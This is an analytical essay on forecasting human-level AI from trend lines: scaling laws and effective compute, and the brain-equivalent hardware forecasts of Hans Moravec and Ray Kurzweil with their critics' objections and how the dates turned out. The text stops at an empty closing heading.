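# Forecasting human-level AI from loss curves and from brain-equivalent hardware

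## How a smooth trend is turned into a date for human-level AI

Some forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence start from a quantity that has changed steadily for years. The forecaster extends its curve, picks a level at which a machine ought to match people, and finds the date when the curve reaches that level. From the 1980s on, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did this with the price of computing, asking when an affordable machine would match the processing power of a human brain. Since about 2020, other forecasters have used scaling laws. These formulas, fitted to experimental results, describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its developers use more computing to train it.

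The method appeals partly because the alternatives are poor. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 dated predictions of AI and found that the experts contradicted one another, and that their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from older predictions that had already failed. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the subject in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a retrospective study in which quantitative trend analyses usually forecast technology better than expert judgment did. He still put very little weight on the trend forecasts of human-level AI that existed then, and his reasons mostly concern the parts of a forecast that the trend does not supply.

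### Computing as a total and as a rate

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine performs each second. Nvidia's A100 chip can do 312 trillion FLOP/s (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*), which comes to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Moravec's estimate for the brain uses an older measure of speed, MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Some instructions compare numbers or move data rather than do arithmetic, so conversions between MIPS and FLOP/s are rough.

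Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, and running compute is the number of FLOP per second a computer must sustain to use it. The rules of thumb in *Estimation*, a guide from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, imply that training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Running the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

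Suppose developers train a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a single A100 about 120 years at full speed. Generating ten tokens a second with the trained model takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of that chip's arithmetic speed, though this ignores memory limits. "As much computing as a brain" could therefore mean either a rate of computation or a total. Forecasts from brain-equivalent hardware compare rates, while forecasts from scaling laws use totals, and converting between them requires specifying how long the machine runs.

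Forecasters usually state growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because steady exponential growth then plots as a straight line. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown much more slowly, by 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year.

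### Loss and effective compute

Loss is a language model's average error in predicting the next token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), one tenth gives 2.3 and one hundredth gives 4.6. A model with an average loss of 2.3 nats does about as well as one that narrows each token down to ten equally likely candidates. A scaling law gives the average loss as a function of model size, data or training compute, usually with a minimum loss that remains at any scale.

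Developers can also lower the loss by finding better methods. Effective compute combines both kinds of gain by multiplying training compute by the factor by which better methods have cut the compute needed since some base year. In a simple example from *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), each year's new methods reach the same performance with half the previous year's compute, so effective compute doubles every 12 months even if training compute stays the same.

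*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from results published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This equals 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, with a range of 0.26 to 0.72. Adding 0.45 to the 0.7 for training compute gives growth in effective compute of about 1.15 orders of magnitude a year.

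The addition assumes that methods improve over time regardless of the scale of the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. In its analysis, the measured gains depend strongly on how much compute a model uses and on which older method they are compared with, so much of what looks like progress from new methods may come from growing compute budgets. If that is right, a forecaster who assumes that budgets level off but methods keep improving at the old rate is counting on gains that would not occur.

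### What the date is a date for

"Human-level AI" has no agreed definition, and many forecasters never give one. Muehlhauser defines it fairly exactly as a machine that performs at least as well as the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He notes that someone interested in jobs might prefer a threshold of 70% of occupations at human cost.

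Two forecasters who agree on every technical point could still publish dates more than 20 years apart because of the cost condition alone, if one requires AI to match human cost and the other accepts 10,000 times that cost. The difference is four orders of magnitude, and cheaper chips alone, at 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, would take more than 23 years to close it.

Transformative AI is a different target from human-level AI. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complains that most people take the term to mean something much smaller, like the "4th industrial revolution". On the measures of human well-being and empowerment that he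 charted, the change after the industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war. The definition specifies the AI's effects but not which human abilities it has, so AI that automated most scientific research but could not look after a child might well be transformative without being human-level.

### Inputs, loss and performance on tasks

Both definitions concern what AI systems can do, or the effects of their doing it. Computing power is an input to building such systems. Loss is more closely related to what they can do because it is a result of training, but it measures how well a model predicts text. Whether the model can repair a program or draft a usable contract has to be tested separately.

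Heim and Koessler describe a chain of imperfect correlations, in which compute correlates with loss and loss correlates with capabilities. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on some of these, performance improved again with further scaling. On other tasks, ability jumped, or appeared to, while loss fell gradually.

Some of the looseness comes from scoring. If further training raises a model's probability for the right answer to a four-choice question from 20% to 35% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the model still gets no credit. A slightly larger improvement would earn full credit. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that scoring loses information in this way across many standard tests and model families. The correlation with compute is strongest for the raw probability of the right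 answer. It weakens when researchers measure that probability as a share of the total for the listed choices, and weakens again when they count correct answers.

The units differ too. Epoch AI tracks capability with its own index, and the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024. Neither that series nor the one for training compute marks the point at which a system could do an accountant's job.

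### The four parts of a forecast

Every forecast of this type has four parts, whether or not the forecaster spells them out.

1. A measured quantity, such as FLOP/s per dollar, or loss at a given amount of training compute.
2. A rule for extrapolating it, such as a constant yearly growth factor or a fitted curve.
3. A threshold: the value at which, according to the forecaster, human-level AI arrives.
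4. A bridge assumption: the premise that reaching the threshold brings general capability with it.

Armstrong and Sotala class plain trend extrapolation as a "non-causal model". Anyone can extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, without knowing what drives it. They also urge readers to look for a prediction's hidden assumptions, since the real disagreements tend to be about those. In trend forecasts of AI, the assumption that links the trend to human-level AI is the easiest part to leave unstated, because the chart looks complete without it.

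If thirty years of measurements lie almost exactly on a line, that is good evidence that the trend is real and some evidence that it will continue for a while. Past regularity is no guarantee, though, as Heim and Koessler point out of scaling laws. Raising the threshold a thousandfold would change the forecast date without changing the data or the fit. The data don't test the bridge either, because every point on the chart comes from a machine below the threshold, and the chart does not record what any of those machines could do. Evidence for the threshold and the bridge has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from neuroscience or from testing machines on tasks.

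Muehlhauser found the evidence for hardware forecasts thin. Estimates of how much computation the brain does differed by many orders of magnitude. The forecasts he took from AI Impacts, a project that studies AI timelines, extrapolated the price of computing and put three key dates at around 2019, between 2027 and 2055, and between 2042 and 2087. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain in computing power for quite a while, yet nobody knew how to build a tiny robot that could find its own energy and build a home in the wild. Some forecasters allowed extra time for the difficulty of software, but every such allowance he had seen seemed to be based on intuition.

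The dates agreed fairly well with surveys of experts. But Muehlhauser suspected that many of the experts had Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations in mind when they answered, which would make the surveys weaker support for those dates.

An older bridge assumption, from chess to general intelligence, has already failed. Muehlhauser's *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016) quotes a history of the field according to which the first AI researchers believed that understanding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human intellectual behavior. One of them, Herbert Simon, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years later, in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. Even an accurate forecast of that match would not have predicted when general intelligence would arrive.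 Predicting text of every kind draws on far more knowledge than chess does, so the episode does not refute the newer forecasts, but it does show that people who know a field well can be confident in a bridge assumption that turns out to be wrong.

### A date worked out

The number of years until the trend reaches the threshold is the distance to the threshold, in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude gained each year. For example, if the threshold is six orders of magnitude away and the trend gains half an order a year, it will take twelve years.

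| Assumption | Distance (orders of magnitude) | Growth (orders a year) | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Threshold two orders higher | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| Threshold two orders lower | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Growth twice as fast | 6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Growth half as fast | 6 | 0.25 | 24 |

A hundredfold error in the threshold moves the date by only four years. A twofold error in the growth rate matters more, since doubling the rate brings the date six years closer and halving it pushes the date back by twelve.

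The faster the trend, the less an error in the threshold changes the forecast. The same hundredfold mistake shifts the date by about 12 years if the forecast uses chip performance per dollar, which grows by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, but by about three years if it uses training compute, which grows by 0.7. A forecaster with a fast trend therefore needs a less precise threshold, as long as the trend lasts.

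But much of the fast trend comes from rising spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for 0.54 of the 0.7 orders of magnitude that training compute grows each year. If spending stopped rising, growth in training compute might drop to something like the chip rate, and a distance that takes under nine years at the current pace would take 35. A single straight line leaves out both this possible slowdown and better methods, which would shorten both figures.

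The table has no row for the bridge assumption because shifting the date by some number of years can't correct for it being wrong. If it is false, the quantity can pass the threshold on schedule without human-level AI arriving. Someone who gives the assumption a 50% chance of being true therefore can't get more than a 50% chance for the date from this calculation, however straight the trend line is.

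Loss laws may give the newer forecasts evidence that Moravec and Kurzweil lacked, or both methods may rely on the same untested inference from a smooth trend to general capability.

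## Moravec's forecast from the computing power of the retina

Hans Moravec came to forecasting through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a mainframe computer see in stereo, but the machine was far too slow to do even that in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, maintained that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls concluding instead that computers had far too little power, and trying to work out how much more they needed.

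Moravec's first estimate, which he wrote up in 1974, compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. It came to about 10¹² operations a second, a million times what AI researchers' machines could do, and people in the field thought it far too pessimistic. His two later estimates started from the retina and were higher, at 10¹³ in *Mind Children* (1988) and 10¹⁴ in 1998.

### From the retina to the whole brain

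The retina is among the best-understood pieces of nervous tissue, and programmers have written robot vision software that does a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, uses that software as a conversion factor between tissue and computing:

1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, each signaling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
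2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Ten million times 100 is a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimeters, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

This works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish, without copying how they do it.

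The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper along with critical comments and Moravec's replies. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, found the hypothesis provocative but complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Other readers criticized the brain estimate. Paul Hughes argued that structures inside each neuron might also compute, which would raise the total at least a hundredfold. Moravec had a good answer, which was that he had started from the output of a whole piece of tissue, so his figure already covers every mechanism that contributes, unless the retina does something that nobody has noticed yet.

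The third step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is much shakier. In 1988 Moravec scaled by number of neurons, which gave him a factor of 10,000 and a total of 10¹³. His essay *The Universal Robot* restates those figures, equating the retina with one Cray 2 supercomputer and the brain with ten thousand. By 1998 he had switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and the factor rose to 100,000. The two estimates differ only because of this change in multiplier. The 1998 paper's own neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give a multiplier of only 1,000 and a total of 10¹².

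Anders Sandberg made much the same point in the peer commentary, but he wrongly concluded that counting neurons showed Moravec's total to be too small. Counting neurons gives a smaller multiplier, and therefore a smaller total. He also objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimized structure and may be a poor guide to the densely connected cortex. His rough estimate, based on the number of signals passing between small columns of cortical cells, was 10¹⁶ a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

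Moravec defended scaling from the retina to the brain by volume on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize computing per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, and that he could not say which. The estimates based on neuron count and on Sandberg's columns differ by four orders of magnitude, with Moravec's in the middle.

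### From a processing speed to a date

To estimate when computers would reach the threshold, Moravec plotted the computing power per $1,000 of 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The curve bent upward even on a logarithmic scale. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be doubling every 12 months.

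Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts the personal computers of 1997 at a little over 100 MIPS, a millionth of the threshold. Closing that gap takes 20 doublings. A tenfold error in the brain estimate changes that number by 3.3, and how many years this adds or removes depends on which doubling rate continues.

| Doubling time | Cost of a tenfold error | 100 million MIPS, starting from 100 MIPS in 1997 |
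|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.6 years | 2037 |
| 18 months | 5.0 years | 2027 |
| 12 months | 3.3 years | 2017 |

Moravec wrote that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s "at the present rate", but doubling every 12 months would have brought it sooner. His date fits the slower pace of the 1980s better. At that pace, Sandberg's hundredfold higher estimate would delay the date by ten years. Assuming a 24-month doubling time instead of a 12-month one delays it by twenty years.

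Supercomputers were much nearer the threshold. The largest of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec expected their successors to have more than enough power within a decade. He did not base his date for human-level AI on them because he thought nobody would use them for it. Physicists needed such machines for simulations that nothing cheaper could run, whereas an artificial person on a twenty-million-dollar computer would only do what millions of inexpensive people could already do. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. His forecast is therefore of hardware parity, the point at which a computer of a given price matches the brain's estimated processing power.

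One reader, David Villa, replied that $20 million would be cheap for a proof that human-level AI is possible, and that a slightly larger sum might buy a machine able to design its own successors. Moravec thought the actual cost would be at least hundreds of millions, and that too few people saw any prospect of a return. He also thought it made more sense to wait, since computing power grows exponentially with time but only linearly with money. He wrote that he preferred to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

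Moravec was wrong about what people would pay. Developers of language models have raised their training budgets year after year, and a curve of the computing power that $1,000 buys does not reflect that increase. But he did foresee the split between training and use. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would process large training sets and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. His threshold covers only the cheaper machines, and he gave no comparable estimate of the computing needed for training.

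### Whether ability follows computing power

To forecast intelligence from hardware, Moravec also needed an assumption linking the two. He claimed that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster computers, and unlike many forecasters, he offered evidence for his assumption. Part of that evidence was a progression of vision tasks from thirty years of research.

| Speed | What a vision program can do |
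|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex gray patches, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of its surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The lower rungs of Moravec's ladder of vision tasks describe working systems, but the top rung, at 10,000 MIPS, is partly a projection. Researchers had demonstrated that task at about 10 MIPS, where it took about an hour, and Moravec calculated how much computing power would make it practical. At 10,000 MIPS, the same computation takes about four seconds. He acknowledged that the data becomes sparse above that level. The ladder spans four orders of magnitude, and his threshold for a human mind is another four above the top rung. Because every rung is a vision task, the ladder is at best indirect evidence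 about language or planning.

His second piece of evidence was that the computers AI researchers used stayed at around 1 MIPS between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. Funding per researcher fell as fast as computing became cheaper. AI programs ran on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, all with roughly the same power. Once the price could fall no further, power began to rise, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In those same years, programs learned to read text and transcribe speech, and robots drove across the country.

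If Moravec was right about the stall, it was something like a natural experiment, and it would explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. But other things changed along with the hardware. One of his examples, the speech recognizer Sphinx II, ran on about 115 MIPS of equipment when Carnegie Mellon researchers demonstrated it in 1992. It learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers, so more data and better statistical methods also contributed to its success.

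Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher could use. If the typical researcher's computer mattered, a funder could speed up AI enormously by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If the most powerful one mattered, Moravec had to show that it had also stayed near 1 MIPS. But Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of processors, before 1990.

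In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, which two of the workstations on his desk could have matched. He also calculated that firing people and giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the remaining 1% would have put those laboratories about seven years ahead, though he expected the political fallout to destroy most of the funding.

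Moravec then sketched a model in which a thousand researchers start with 100-MIPS workstations, the cost of computing halves every year, and their machines reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the same budget went to ten researchers with supercomputers, they would have enough power by year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without a production function, a rule giving the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and amount of computing. He was right, because the model predicts when the hardware will be powerful enough and then assumes that the research will be finished at the same time. Once Moravec had granted that researchers' labor could also be a bottleneck, his hardware curve alone could not determine the date of human-level AI.

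Hanson also suspected a selection effect. Progress in vision, speech and chess had tracked computer speed, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by knowledge, where a faster machine might not help. Wlodzislaw Duch pointed to the Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second and had achieved little. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is a thousandth the size of a human's and nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, yet AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionth of a human brain's computing power. That is a strong argument that they needed far more computing power, but it doesn't show that more would be enough.

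Language models have since weakened Hanson's distinction. They acquire a great deal of knowledge by training on text, which takes enormous amounts of computing. A field limited by knowledge can therefore still advance as computers get faster, provided that someone finds a way to use computing to acquire that knowledge. In 1998 nobody had shown that this would work for language in general.

### Chess and a mathematical proof

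Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the near-equal match as support for the retina calculation.

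This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. It would have been about a third with the 1988 estimate and about one in three thousand with Sandberg's, and it is hard to see what would have ruled out either. The comparison also depends on how Deep Blue played. A program that was better at choosing which positions to examine could have matched Kasparov while examining fewer, and the same reasoning would then have produced a different figure for Kasparov.

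Another of Moravec's examples fits his scale even less well. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and executed about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ instructions, as many as a human brain performs in a second and a half on Moravec's scale.

Moravec's explanation was that people are bad at formal reasoning because evolution never selected for it. He put human capacity for general calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This picture accounts for EQP, but it also means that the computing power machines need to overtake people ranges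 from a tiny fraction of the brain's to all of it, depending on the task. In 1998 Moravec expected the flood to cover the last peaks, at 100 million MIPS, within another half century.

### 2010 or 2028

Readers disagree about when Moravec predicted human-level AI in *Mind Children* (1988). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who rejects forecasts based on the brain's use of resources, thinks the prediction was for by about 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano and others read it as about 2028.

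Moravec wrote in the book that, if the trend continued, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach the necessary 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. In the heading of that section, he predicts human equivalence in 40 years, which means 2028. Two pages later, he describes the robot that will work alongside people in half a century, around 2038, with reasoning far better than a human's and with perception and movement about as good.

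The book does give 2010, but as the date of a sufficiently powerful supercomputer. Yudkowsky's reading depends on the inference that, if computing power is what matters, AI should arrive with the first machine that has enough of it. Moravec had a reason to reject that inference. In the 1970s he had imagined a crash program, first an Apollo-scale effort that might take ten years, then a supercomputer in about twenty years if AI received the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s, as he recalls, even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, and he based the book's forecast on cheap machines.

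His other statements from the period fit the later dates. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), he said that *Mind Children* gave 2030 as the date for enough computing power for practical human-level AI, and that his new book, *Robot*, gave about 2025. Faster growth in computing power during the 1990s had more than offset his higher estimate for the brain. He also remembered lowering the price of the machine from $10,000 to $1,000 between the two books, although the sentence in *Mind Children* already says $1,000. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, the interviewer Dike Blair took the first book to mean that machines would equal people by 2040. A forecast from a 1995 *Wired* article, collected by Elon University, gives the same year for robots that do every job at least as well as people.

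Christiano's reading is therefore much closer to the text, though 2028 is better understood as the date for affordable hardware than for human-level AI. In the 1998 interview, Moravec allowed ten years each for lizardlike, mouselike, monkeylike and humanlike robots. He said the work would take another 40 years at that pace, but that "vigorous young developers" might do it in under 30.

### When supercomputers passed the threshold

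The 1988 forecast for supercomputers came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, and several other machines had already passed that mark. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), calls the forecast for the $1,000 machine remarkably accurate too, though how much computing $1,000 buys today depends on which operations one counts.

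By 2008, supercomputers had also passed Moravec's higher threshold from 1998. That year IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, became the first computer to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten times his figure if one FLOP counts as one instruction. Its owners wanted it for simulating nuclear weapons, roughly the kind of use Moravec had predicted for such machines. AI was still nowhere near human level. Several driverless cars had completed a course through mock city streets in a US military research competition the year before, but no program could hold an open-ended conversation or learn an ordinary office job.

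That gap neither refutes nor supports Moravec's forecast. He had never expected anyone to use those machines for AI. In 2008 the hardware existed, but nobody knew what program to run on it, so access to Roadrunner would not have let researchers build a human-level system. Moravec had assumed that decades of commercial robotics would produce the software.

### Moravec's own verdict in 2026

Moravec withdrew from public life a few years after *Robot* appeared. In April 2026, at 77, he agreed to an interview for *New York* magazine. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he thinks AI is developing broadly as he predicted and will not need much longer.

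Moravec also said he had made a large mistake in expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that engineers designed for particular abilities, with rules that permitted some behavior and forbade other behavior. He was surprised by the success of language models, which are neural networks that develop their abilities from data with little human design. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on such networks down the corridor from him at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec saw them as a cargo cult, an imitation of a structure that nobody understood. He expressed a similar view in his 1998 replies, writing that more specialized ways of organizing control and learning seemed much better than neural nets for robots.

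The order of events surprised him too. He had expected robots to have a lizard's perception and movement by 2010 and to develop humanlike intelligence as they advanced from there. Instead, he now spends much of his day talking to ChatGPT about nuclear power and starship designs, while he says the robot vacuum cleaner in his house is the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s. His case for the bridge assumption relied on the route he had expected, and most of the steps he had planned between the housefly and the human being never took place. His hardware dates are unaffected because they did not depend on that route.

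## Kurzweil's forecast from the falling price of computing

Ray Kurzweil, who had earlier built speech recognizers and reading machines for the blind, looked, like Moravec, for the year in which $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a brain has. He also offered a theory of why the price of computing should fall at an increasing rate, and a separate argument about where the software would come from. His date for human-level AI, 2029, depends on both.

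### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which each stage provides better tools for building the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He argues that any single technology eventually levels off, but engineers then switch to another. By his count, computing had already gone through electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next, so his forecast did not rely on Moore's law.

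His main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines from the twentieth century. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. To explain this, he wrote a small model in which computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

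V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

These equations give ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computing, N, grow exponentially too, so that dW/dt = c₂NV. The growth rate now grows exponentially as well, which he calls double exponential growth. The curve he fitted for calculations per second per $1,000 in year y is:

10^(6 × 3.4^((y − 1900)/100) − 11)

The acceleration in the model depends on the assumption that each additional unit of knowledge takes the same amount of computing, however much engineers already know. If that amount rises by even a small fixed percentage every time knowledge doubles, and spending keeps rising at a steady rate, computing power per dollar settles into ordinary exponential growth.

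The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* on a group blog in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005). One reader, Tyler Emerson, defended the hardware trend, arguing that a century of data across five technologies put the burden of proof on the doubters. Another reader replied that many things continue for hundreds of years and then stop.

The trend has continued so far, but it has stopped accelerating. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for AI chips since 2023 means a doubling about every 21 months, which is slower than in the 1990s.

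### How much computing the brain does

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power by scaling up from three of its parts:

1. Moravec's retina calculation, which Kurzweil scaled by weight, gives about 10¹⁴ calculations a second.
2. Lloyd Watts, who builds software models of human hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of its neurons. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 10¹⁴ again.
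3. A simulation at the University of Texas reproduced 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum with 10⁸ calculations a second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 10¹⁵.

Kurzweil then adopted 10¹⁶ calculations a second as a cautious figure. This is close to his 2001 estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶, which he got by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. For copying a particular person's mind he allowed 10¹⁹, because simulating each signal in detail might take a thousand calculations.

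Kurzweil thought the three estimates corroborated each other because they agreed. But all three depend on the same uncertain step, scaling up from a small piece of tissue to the whole brain, so they could agree and all be wrong. Moravec himself, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), called that step "a risky extrapolation". Still, according to a later investigation for Open Philanthropy, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that figure is within Kurzweil's range.

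He also argued that errors in this estimate hardly matter. According to the book, an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life beyond recognition, by only about eight years. That holds only if growth accelerates as he expected. At a constant 49% a year, the delay would be 17 years.

### Why 2029 falls after hardware parity

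Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020. His chart showed general-purpose processors reaching that level in 2025, but he chose an earlier date because special-purpose chips and idle computers on the internet could supply extra power. His 2001 essay gives both 2023 and "around 2020" for a slightly higher threshold.

Kurzweil called brain-equivalent hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. By his account, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain-scan databases were both doubling every year, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he expected effective models of most of the brain within two decades. In the book, he allows about ten years after the hardware arrives for the software to be developed. He therefore predicts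 that by the end of the 2020s computers will pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human.

Kurzweil thought the task manageable because the human genome is small. It holds about 800 million bytes, which he thought would compress to between 30 and 100 million, less than the program code of Microsoft Word. The brain's initial design must therefore be fairly compact, with learning supplying the rest. This is a good argument that a short program for intelligence exists, but such a program could still be very hard to find.

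The ten years are the weak point. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, points out that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress. We may be able to predict from the doubling of resolution when a scanner will see every synapse, but not when somebody will understand what the circuits do. The 2029 date also seems to predate this version of the argument, since the publisher's description of Kurzweil in *The Singularity is Nearer* traces it to his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

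His argument for the later date of 2045, when he expects the Singularity, has a similar gap. He calculated that by then each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. New computers would already match all human brains each year in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts found no reason why the threshold should be a billion times that capacity.

### What brain scanning contributed

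Brain scans contributed almost nothing to today's AI systems. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes language models as learning from the statistics of text and from feedback on their answers. Neuroscience had an earlier, looser influence. Artificial neurons are crude simplifications of real ones, and some image-recognition networks borrowed their layered structure from mid-century studies of the visual cortex. Models of most of the human brain had not arrived by 2025. The complete wiring diagram that neuroscientists celebrated in 2024 was of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.

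In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also wrote that developers might train massively parallel neural nets to understand language, and that computers would be able to read on their own by the second decade of the century. People could then have them read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This roughly describes how developers train language models, but Kurzweil thought copying the brain was the more compelling plan.

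Kurzweil later claimed in Fortune's *can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013) that the whole neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, runs a single algorithm. Language models show that one learning procedure can produce a wide range of skills, though their developers did not get it from the neocortex.

His critics were wrong about software too. When Quiggin posted an earlier version of his review, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), one reader objected that there is no Moore's law for software quality. Another said that usable speech recognition was still far off, even though computers had become several orders of magnitude faster since the late 1980s. Speech recognition, at least, has since become routine, largely because faster hardware let researchers train neural networks with far more computing power and on far more speech.

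### What $1,000 buys

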